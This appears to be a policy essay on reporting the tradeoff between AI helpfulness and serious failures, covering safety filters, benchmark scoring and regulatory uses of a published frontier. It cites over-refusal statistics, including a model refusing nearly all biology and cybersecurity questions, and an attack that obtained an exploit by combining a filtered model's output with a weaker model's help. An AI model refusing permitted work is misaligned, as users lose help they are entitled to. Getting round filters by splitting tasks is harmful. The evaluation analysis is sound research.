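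The card also reports outside attacks on the filter and the effort behind them. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. It obtained no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it obtained one by combining the model's harmless-looking output with help from a weaker model.

### Scoring a diverted request

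The filters also made it hard for outsiders to measure Fable 5's helpfulness. At launch, a flagged request in Anthropic's own apps went to Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. A flagged request through the API got a refusal, unless the programmer had switched on the fallback. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, collected the results of several independent testers. One of them, Vals AI, scored the model both ways:

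| Test | Fallback answers counted (%) | Refusals counted as failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (broad mix of work tasks) | 75.14 | 74.92 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18 | 55.56 |

The choice barely affects the broad index, but on the science questions it moves Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The gap of nearly 38 points implies that the filter flagged at least about 38% of those questions, since a fallback can only add points on questions that Fable 5 did not answer.

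Both scores are valid. The first describes the service that people using the apps received, and the second describes what programmers received if they had not enabled the fallback. A developer should score helpfulness on what the user gets, and publish both scores if it offers both services. The same rule has to apply to safety, so if a weaker model answers the diverted requests, its harmful responses count toward the system's failure rate.

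Some testers instead separated the two models' results. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long computer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself. The pass rate was 17.6% when the filter brought in Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. The tasks that triggered the filter may have been harder, so the weaker model may not account for the whole drop.

How often the filter intervened depended mostly on who was asking. Anthropic put the average at under 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis, which runs a widely used index of model ability, found that the filter diverted about 8% of its tasks. The figure was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam and nearly 100% on Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions, so a biologist could have learned almost nothing from a single average.

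### Testing one model with and without its filters

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why both configurations matter. SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, tested OpenAI's model before its release in November 2026, running the same checkpoint under several sets of safeguards. In a test that asked for help evading biological screening, every version with the full production safeguards refused every request. But an early version rarely refused when OpenAI switched off the separate biology filters. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the filters.

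With production safeguards on, the refusal rate was 100% both before and after the fix, so tests of the full system alone would not have revealed that only the first version depended entirely on its filters.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) when it released the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's statement that the company adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing jailbreak resistance get worse. Such an adjustment creates two operating points for nearly the same model. A developer that measured harmful compliance and over-refusal before and after it would have a short section of the tradeoff curve with almost no extra work.

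### Changes without a baseline

Google DeepMind reports less, and its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card gives automated safety results as differences from Gemini 3.6 Flash. On the main text test, where lower is better, the new model was 1.17 percentage points worse. That would more than triple violations if the earlier rate was 0.5%, but would hardly matter if it was 20%. The card describes the two models as similar, with "low unjustified refusals". Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* uses the same format but labels a 0.10-point rise "non-egregious", which at least indicates its severity.

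Independent trackers draw frontiers for other quantities. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), describes a chart by Artificial Analysis that plots ability against cost per task. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 at $4, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 65 at $26.54. None of these models both scores higher and costs less than another. Each extra point costs about 60 cents more per task when moving from Sol to Astra, and about $7.50 more when moving from Astra to Fable. Buyers can read this tradeoff off the chart, but they have no such chart for serious failures.

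### Why low over-refusal is not usefulness

Anthropic's over-refusal table reports how often a model refuses harmless requests, which is too narrow to supply the missing measure of helpfulness. A model that answers every harmless question badly has an over-refusal rate of zero. So does one that answers every question about medicine doses with advice to ask a pharmacist, if the judge does not count that as a refusal. OpenAI's measure is somewhat broader because it also covers excessive or judgmental caveats.

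The measured refusal rate also depends on which parts of the system are running. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on the API. Vals AI, using the same API, found that it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The requests differed, but the results differ mainly because Anthropic's test left out the filters. Both results can be correct, and neither measures how useful the answers were.

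Over-refusal still belongs in a report as a diagnostic, because it helps explain why a model is less helpful. It is a poor axis on its own because the API rates in the table range only from 0% to 0.59%, which leaves little room to distinguish good models from excellent ones.

The tables and charts above also do not show which alternatives the company tried, what it would have gained or lost by choosing a neighboring setting, or how often the judge was wrong. The test requests do not represent ordinary traffic, so readers cannot estimate how many failures would occur in practice by multiplying the failure rates by a number of users.

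### A report template

A full report would combine Anthropic's error bars and two configurations, OpenAI's attacker budgets, and SecureBio's comparison with and without filters. The example below continues with checkpoints P to T and adds a filter. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | What the developer states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Axes | Exact definitions of both measures | Helpfulness: share of responses that raters prefer to a fixed baseline's. Failures: seriously harmful responses per 100,000 requests, confirmed by people |
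| Request population | Source, dates and share of malicious requests | 500,000 requests sampled at random from one month of use, with their original system prompts and tools; 0.5% malicious |
| Settings swept | What varied, how many settings, how the shortlist arose | 20 weights on harm, one training seed each; five checkpoints shortlisted before the final test |
| Points | Every shortlisted checkpoint, with joint uncertainty | See the next table |
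| Chosen point | The choice and the rule behind it | R, the most helpful checkpoint with upper bounds below 30 failures without the filter and 10 with it |
| Slope | Cost of a step in each direction | Toward Q: 3 points of helpfulness for 8 fewer failures. Toward T: 6 points for 20 more |
| Judge accuracy | Misses, false flags and human review | Caught 188 of 200 known failures; wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 acceptable responses; people reviewed every flag |
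| Filter | Its error rates and what the user receives | Misses about 25% of failures and blocks 1% of harmless responses; the user sees a refusal |
| Attackers | Team, access, time and result | Six testers, 200 hours, 30 harmful goals: 9 reached without the filter, 2 with it |

The results for the five checkpoints are:

| Checkpoint | Helpfulness, no filter (%) | Failures, no filter | Helpfulness, with filter (%) | Failures, with filter |
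|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 56 | 5 (2.5–8.8) | 55.4 | 1.2 (0.2–3.5) |
| Q | 61 | 12 (7.8–17.5) | 60.4 | 3.0 (1.2–6.2) |
| R | 64 | 20 (14.5–26.8) | 63.4 | 5.0 (2.5–8.8) |
| S | 63 | 29 (22.3–37.1) | 62.4 | 7.2 (4.1–11.6) |
| T | 70 | 40 (32.0–49.3) | 69.3 | 10.0 (6.3–15.1) |

The helpfulness estimates are accurate to within about 2 points. The intervals are slightly wider than before because there are now 20 intervals instead of ten, so each needs 99.75% confidence. The report could also give the probability that R dominates S.

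**The chosen point.** The developer set its two limits before the final test. P, Q and R meet both, and R is the most helpful of them. One limit applies without the filter, because some attackers will get past it. A reader who trusts the filter completely and would accept about 10 failures per 100,000 may disagree with the developer's choice for a specific reason, since the table shows that T would have been about 6 points more helpful.

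**The slope.** One percentage point of helpfulness is 1,000 more preferred responses per 100,000 requests. Without the filter, moving from R to Q would give up about 375 preferred responses for each failure avoided, and moving from R to T would gain about 300 for each failure added. Behind the filter, these figures rise to about 1,500 and 1,200, because the filter already catches three failures in four. By choosing R, the developer has in effect valued avoiding one failure at somewhere between those two amounts.

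The slope with the filter is much less certain than it looks. R had 25 failures in the final test and Q had 15, and two equally safe checkpoints would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time. The developer should publish the raw counts so that readers can see this uncertainty.

Of R's 100 unfiltered failures, 40 were on ordinary requests, a rate of about 8 per 100,000, and 60 were on the 2,500 malicious requests, a rate of 2.4%. A company that expects twice the share of malicious requests can use these rates to calculate its own overall rate, about 32 per 100,000 instead of 20.

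Since the judge caught 94% of known failures, the developer should divide R's results by 0.94. The upper bounds become 28.5 without the filter and 9.4 with it, so R still narrowly meets both limits. The correction is least reliable for the filtered results. If the judge and the filter were trained on similar examples, they will tend to miss the same failures, which would reach users without appearing in either column. People should therefore read a sample of the responses that both the judge and the filter passed.

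A company worried about revealing how it trains its models could still publish this. In the example, readers need the measured results for P to T and a general description of what varied, but not the training data or the exact weights.

Cost is a more serious objection, because few companies will train 20 versions of their most capable model for a report. A company could instead vary only the system prompt and filter thresholds, which requires no training. Anthropic already tests its models with and without the claude.ai prompt, and testing three more prompts of intermediate strictness would give five points instead of two. Retraining could probably achieve better tradeoffs than those on this curve, but the curve would still show what the company could have changed on the day of release.

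## How regulators could use a published frontier

A company that published results for all five checkpoints from P to T would go well beyond what the main AI disclosure laws require. Those laws focus on the model a company releases, and none requires a measure of helpfulness alongside the safety results.

### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as its intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law treats a risk as catastrophic only if it involves a single incident in which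 the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition would exclude a model that gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice, one at a time.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its list of required contents for a transparency report is nearly identical to California's (New York State Assembly, 2026). The act also lets a new state office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so the office could perhaps ask companies to publish a frontier without a new law. However, the clause's examples are incident information, sharing plans and safety frameworks, so a company might argue that results for unreleased versions go beyond what the clause allows.

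Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the same summaries in a machine-readable format. From 2028 it also requires an annual independent audit of large developers, which neither of the other states does (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An earlier draft of the California bill included audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the legislature dropped them. The Illinois auditor can read unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary, but only checks whether the company complied with the law, so a company could pass the audit and still release a dominated model.

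The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. Companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judges that the Code goes far beyond current industry practice but will improve safety only if companies adopt it widely. The Code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to a framework that states when they consider a risk acceptable, and they must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. Before release, they also submit a Model Report, which must describe how the company intends the model to behave and which topics it should refuse, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

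| Rules | Start | Main disclosure by large developers | Anything beyond the released model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Commission can enforce the underlying law since August 2026 | Framework and Model Report, to the AI Office | Comparison of risks with and without safeguards |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Public framework and risk summaries | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use |
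| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | As in California, plus audit reports | As in California |

The last column contains only partial exceptions. A summary of risk from internal use may cover a model that the company never releases, and a comparison with and without safeguards gives two safety results for one model. Neither shows which other settings the company tried or how helpful they were.

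Companies could use such evidence under the Code, which encourages methods that reduce a specific risk without giving up useful abilities, such as limiting biological threats while preserving medical research. A company can show that it has done this only by measuring both the risk and the abilities.

### Four possible uses

A regulator could use a frontier in four ways. None of the four sets of rules provides for any of them.

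| Use | Status for AI models | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a dominated choice | Proposal | The "less discriminatory alternative" in US discrimination law |
| Setting a maximum failure rate | Proposal | Risk thresholds that companies set for themselves |
| Reading the slope as a price | Proposal | None in the four sets of rules |
| Judging whether a safer design was available | Possible in existing lawsuits, but largely untested | The "reasonable alternative design" in US product-liability law |

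### Detecting a dominated choice

If a company releases a dominated model, its users get more failures with no gain in helpfulness. A regulator can object to this without deciding how much extra helpfulness would justify a failure, so this is the least controversial of the four uses. The objection assumes that the better version existed at the time of release, that the measured difference is not due to chance, and that the two axes cover what matters. The last assumption is the weakest, because the released model may be twice as fast, or better in languages that the test left out. A regulator therefore has good reason to demand an explanation for a dominated choice, but not to impose an automatic fine.

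US discrimination law offers the closest precedent. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, describe the usual test for a policy with a *disparate impact*, meaning that it harms one group more than another:

1. The challenger shows that the harm falls disproportionately on a protected group.
2. The company shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
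3. The policy is still unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need.

In lending, the third step of a disparate-impact case is the search for a "less discriminatory alternative". If the alternative must serve the need equally well, this step tests whether the company's choice was dominated, where disparity corresponds to failures and accuracy or profit corresponds to helpfulness. The precedent is now stronger as a method than as federal policy, because an April 2025 executive order directed US agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

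Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, approach the third step by estimating the frontier itself. They represent each possible algorithm by its pair of error rates for two groups, $e$. Since algorithms may randomize, the set $\mathcal{E}$ of achievable pairs is convex, and its *support function* describes it completely:

$$h(q)=\sup_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\ q^{\top}e$$

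This is the highest weighted sum of any achievable pair under weights $q$, which are negative when lower errors are better. An algorithm lies on the edge of the set only if it reaches that maximum for some weights. When higher scores are better on both measures, an undominated algorithm must reach the maximum with weights that are not negative. Model B from the earlier example of a dent doesn't reach it with any such weights, and a mixture of A and C dominates it.

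A regulator has only a sample of data, so Liu and Molinari estimate $h$ and its sampling error and base their tests on both. A challenger could use such a test to argue that a less discriminatory alternative exists. But the tests depend on convexity, so a developer would fail for releasing B even with good reasons not to mix two models. The tests do not suit CVaR either, because it can create dents in the frontier that mixing cannot remove. Liu and Molinari also estimate an algorithm's distance from the fairest achievable point. The distance from the *safest* achievable model would be less informative, because that model may refuse everything.

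### Testing for a better algorithm

Auerbach and colleagues ask a narrower question, whether *any* permitted algorithm beats the current one, and so avoid estimating the whole frontier. Their method also allows for practical restrictions, such as a fixed number of places in a program:

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Use the first half to find a candidate that looks better.
3. On the second half, test whether the candidate is more accurate for each group and has a smaller gap between the groups. The candidate has to win all three comparisons, so the largest of the three p-values counts.
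4. Repeat with new splits, and conclude that a better algorithm exists only if the median p-value is below 0.025. This keeps the chance of a false conclusion at or below 5% in large samples.

Repeating the test across splits and reporting the median protects against manipulation, because a lucky median is much harder to get than a single lucky result. Someone who ran a single-split test 14 times and reported only the best result would have a 51% chance of a false finding if the runs were independent.

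Auerbach and colleagues applied the method to a hospital that used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a program of extra care. The algorithm gave each of 48,784 patients a risk score, and the hospital automatically enrolled those in the top 3%. The enrolled Black patients had more chronic illnesses than the enrolled White patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get in. The team counted an algorithm as more accurate if the patients it enrolled in each group had more illnesses, and as fairer if the gap between the groups was smaller. The first of seven splits gave these results:

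| | Hospital's algorithm | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | 6.33 | 7.44 |
| Illnesses per enrolled White patient | 5.14 | 7.35 |
| Gap | 1.19 | 0.09 |

The median p-value was 0.0001, which is strong evidence that the hospital could have had a better algorithm. The data also supported reducing the gap by up to 64% without losing accuracy for either group, so a hospital could not have successfully defended its algorithm as necessary for that accuracy.

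However, the result depended on how the team defined accuracy. The hospital's algorithm predicts health costs, and when the team measured accuracy by costs instead of illnesses, the test did not establish an improvement. There may still be a better algorithm that the search was too weak to find.

The same reasoning applies to checkpoints R and S. Suppose the developer had released S (63% helpfulness, 145 failures in 500,000 requests), and the regulator had named R (64%, 100 failures) as the candidate before the final test. If the two sets of results are independent, the p-value is 0.002 for failures but 0.15 for helpfulness. The p-value for the claim that R is better on both measures is the larger of the two, so the regulator could not draw that conclusion.

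Now suppose the regulator will accept a loss of up to one percentage point of helpfulness. The p-value for helpfulness falls to 0.02, and the regulator can conclude that R fails less often and is at most one point less helpful. Auerbach and colleagues' method permits such margins. The regulator would have to fix the margin in advance, because with a large enough margin it could find fault with almost any release.

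### Where the analogy fails for rare failures

The hospital already had every patient's health record, so the researchers could calculate how a candidate model would have performed without enrolling anyone. Testing a new version of a language model requires generating new responses and having someone judge them. Retraining one of the most capable language models is also expensive, while the hospital's candidates were ordinary statistical models that cost little to fit.

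Comparing models on rare failures also requires far more data. Suppose a candidate lowers the failure rate from 20 to 10 per 100,000 requests. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating this at the 0.025 significance level, a regulator would need about 240,000 responses from each model. If the rates were 2 and 1 per 100,000, it would need about 2.4 million from each. Finding the candidate would take more data.

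A regulator should use an exact test for counts, because the method's p-values come from the bootstrap, which is unreliable with only a few failures. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the results vary. If the released model fails three times and the candidate never does, the bootstrap gives a p-value of about 0.08, while an exact test gives 0.125.

Discrimination law can also aim for no gap between groups, because an algorithm can meet that target and still be useful, whereas a language model may avoid all failures only by answering nothing. Attackers also change their requests to defeat a model, while the hospital's patients did not change their records to defeat the algorithm. A test on past data can therefore show that one version was more resistant to known attack methods, but not that it would have resisted new ones.

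### Setting a maximum failure rate

A regulator could instead set a limit on serious failures and let developers meet it however they like. This assumes that the regulator can define a serious failure, choose a realistic population of requests, and measure the rate accurately enough to enforce the limit. The frontier would help the regulator choose the limit, because it shows how much helpfulness each further reduction costs. Without the filter, the example gives:

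| Step | Failures avoided per 100,000 | Helpfulness lost (points) | Loss per failure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| T to R | 20 | 6 | 0.30 |
| R to Q | 8 | 3 | 0.38 |
| Q to P | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |

Beyond Q, each gain in helpfulness adds nearly twice as many failures as before, so a regulator might aim for Q's failure rate of 12. But if it requires the whole confidence interval to lie below the limit, it should not set the limit at 12, because Q's interval reaches 17.5 and Q would be excluded. A limit of 18 would admit Q and exclude R.

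The main objection is that one limit doesn't suit every use. A hospital pharmacist needs detailed answers about drug doses more than most people do, and a limit strict enough for the public could make a model useless to the pharmacist. Separate limits for separate services would help but would require more testing. A limit on the failure rate also doesn't account for scale, because the number of failures grows with the number of requests. That is a good reason to set stricter limits for larger services, which can also afford the testing those limits require.

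Nobody sets such a number today. Under the EU Code and the three state laws, companies define their own risk thresholds, which mostly concern a model's capabilities. A limit of one in a million would also be hard to enforce, since showing compliance would take three million responses even if none of them failed.

### Reading the slope as a price

If a developer knows its curve and chooses freely, the slope at the chosen point is the number of preferred responses it would give up to avoid one more failure. In the example, a developer that chose R without the filter would value avoiding one failure at between 300 and 375 preferred responses. But the developer may instead have followed an internal limit, run out of time before a launch, or cared about something that neither axis measures. The slope is also noisy, and nobody knows what 300 preferred responses are worth to the people who receive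 them.

The number of preferred responses given up to avoid one more failure is more useful for comparing two products. Suppose that number is 300 for a company's homework assistant and 50 for its customer-service bot, and that the failures are equally severe. The company could allow one more failure in the first product, gaining 300 preferred responses, and prevent three in the second, losing 150. It would end up with two fewer failures and 150 more preferred responses. A regulator could point this out without deciding how many preferred responses a company should give up to avoid a failure.

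Even so, the additional failure would harm someone who uses the homework assistant, and that person gains nothing from a safer customer-service bot. If the assistant's users are mostly children, for instance, it is sensible to give up more helpfulness per failure prevented there than in the customer-service bot.

### Judging whether a safer design was available

Product-liability law can apply to undominated choices as well as dominated ones. Under a widely used American test, a design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. The alternative may cost more or work slightly less well. A court would therefore have to decide, for example, whether 8 fewer failures per 100,000 requests justified giving up 3 points of helpfulness to move from R to Q.

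This use relies on existing law, but courts have little experience applying it to a language model's settings, and whether a model counts as a product is still disputed in the United States. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly treats software as a product.

Causation is the hardest premise to establish from a frontier. A claimant usually has to show that the alternative would more likely than not have prevented the particular harm. R fails 20 times per 100,000 requests and Q 12 times. If Q fails on the same requests as R, only less often, it would prevent 8 of R's 20 failures, or 40%. If Q fails on entirely different requests, it would prevent all 20. The claimant can't tell from the published rates which case applies, and would need to send the harmful request to Q many times and count the failures.

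The new state laws do not settle whether plaintiffs may use a company's disclosures. Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations of the acts themselves, while California has no comparable clause, as Wilson Sonsini notes. But New York's act does not affect remedies under other laws. Someone suing under ordinary product-liability law could probably cite a published frontier as evidence.

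### A precedent from diagnostic tests

Medical regulators already deal with products that have an adjustable tradeoff. Software that scores X-rays for signs of cancer flags patients whose scores are above a threshold, and lowering the threshold finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. This tradeoff is usually shown with an ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the share of cancers found against the share of healthy patients flagged at every threshold. US rules for software that helps radiologists assess suspicious lesions (21 CFR 892.2060) list this plot among their examples of appropriate accuracy measures.

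Suppose one threshold finds 95% of cancers and flags 20% of healthy patients, and a higher one finds 85% and flags 5%. If 10 in 1,000 people have cancer, the lower threshold finds one more cancer per 1,000 people but raises about 149 more false alarms. A clinic with many high-risk patients may prefer the lower threshold, while a general screening program may prefer the higher one. Neither could compare the two if only one pair of rates were published.

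The ROC curve is easy to produce because one set of scored images gives every point on it. A safety filter's curve is also easy to produce, because a developer can vary the filter's threshold using responses that people have already judged. A training sweep takes more work because each setting needs a new model. The precedent therefore supports requiring the curve for filters more strongly than requiring a training sweep, and filters would be a practical place for regulators to start.

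### Choosing flattering tests and alternatives

A company that writes its own test can pick easy requests. It can also pick bad alternatives, for example by training four poor versions next to the one it wants to release, so that the release looks like the best available choice. Outside testing addresses the problem of easy requests well. Suppose a company reports 5 failures per 100,000 requests when the true rate is 20. An auditor tests 60,000 fresh requests and rejects the claim if 7 or more fail. The auditor would catch the false claim about 95% of the time and would wrongly reject an accurate claim of 5 about 3% of the time.

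Weak alternatives are harder to detect. An auditor could choose a few of the sweep's settings, or try different system prompts and filter thresholds on the released model. The state laws also prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management. A company that left its best alternative out of a published frontier might break that rule, but only if the failures concerned catastrophic risk and the omission was not a reasonable mistake made in good faith.

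Companies also measure different things, so their curves may not be comparable. Regulators can still detect a dominated choice, read the slope and judge a safer design, because these all compare a company's model with its own alternatives. Only a common maximum failure rate requires companies to measure failure the same way. But as the hospital example shows, a company allowed to choose its own measure of performance may choose the one on which nothing beats its product. A regulator should therefore specify at least one measure itself.

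### Secrecy, attackers and cost

Companies will object that a frontier reveals trade secrets, but they could publish the scores and file the settings behind them confidentially. Legal mechanisms for this already exist. California, New York and Illinois let companies redact trade secrets if they explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. All three states also exempt reports on internal use from public-records requests. In Illinois, a company may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies. However, outside researchers could not check settings filed confidentially, so this approach works only if the regulator employs people who can.

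Attackers might learn what to type from a detailed breakdown of failure rates, but not from the overall rates. If a filter misses 2% of dangerous requests in most subjects and 25% in one, publishing the table would show attackers which subject to target. The company should keep the breakdown in the confidential filing, at least until it has fixed the weakness.

The final test of the five checkpoints takes 2.5 million responses, about 3,000 human reviews and 25,000 helpfulness comparisons. At assumed prices of one cent per response, $5 per review and $1 per comparison, the test costs about $65,000. A company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the state laws' heavier duties, can easily afford this, but it is a serious expense for a start-up. The EU Code also provides for simpler compliance by small and medium-sized companies. A small developer could report a few filter thresholds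 for a single model instead of a training sweep.

### When a search creates evidence

The most serious objection is that mandatory disclosure could discourage companies from looking for safer settings. If a company runs a sweep and still releases a less safe model, it has a document showing that a safer version existed, which could be used as evidence against it. It can avoid creating that document by not running the sweep. Experiments published in 2000 by the economist W. Kip Viscusi give this concern some support. Mock jurors tended to punish companies more when the companies had weighed the cost of safety against lives beforehand.

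Fair-lending law has a partial solution. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that tests itself for discrimination, for instance by sending people to pose as borrowers, can keep the results out of court if it acts to correct any likely violation. The privilege covers only information the test creates, so the lender's ordinary loan files remain available as evidence.

A similar rule for AI, which is only a proposal, could make results from a sweep inadmissible as proof of past fault if the company adopted the safer setting, or filed its reasons for not doing so, within 60 days. The released model's failure rate and records of actual incidents would stay admissible. A company that found a clearly better version and did nothing about it for a year would lose the protection.

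With protection alone, doing nothing would still be the easiest option. Regulators would also need to require large developers to run a minimum search, such as testing five settings of the filter and system prompt for every major release, so that having no results would count against a company rather than help it.
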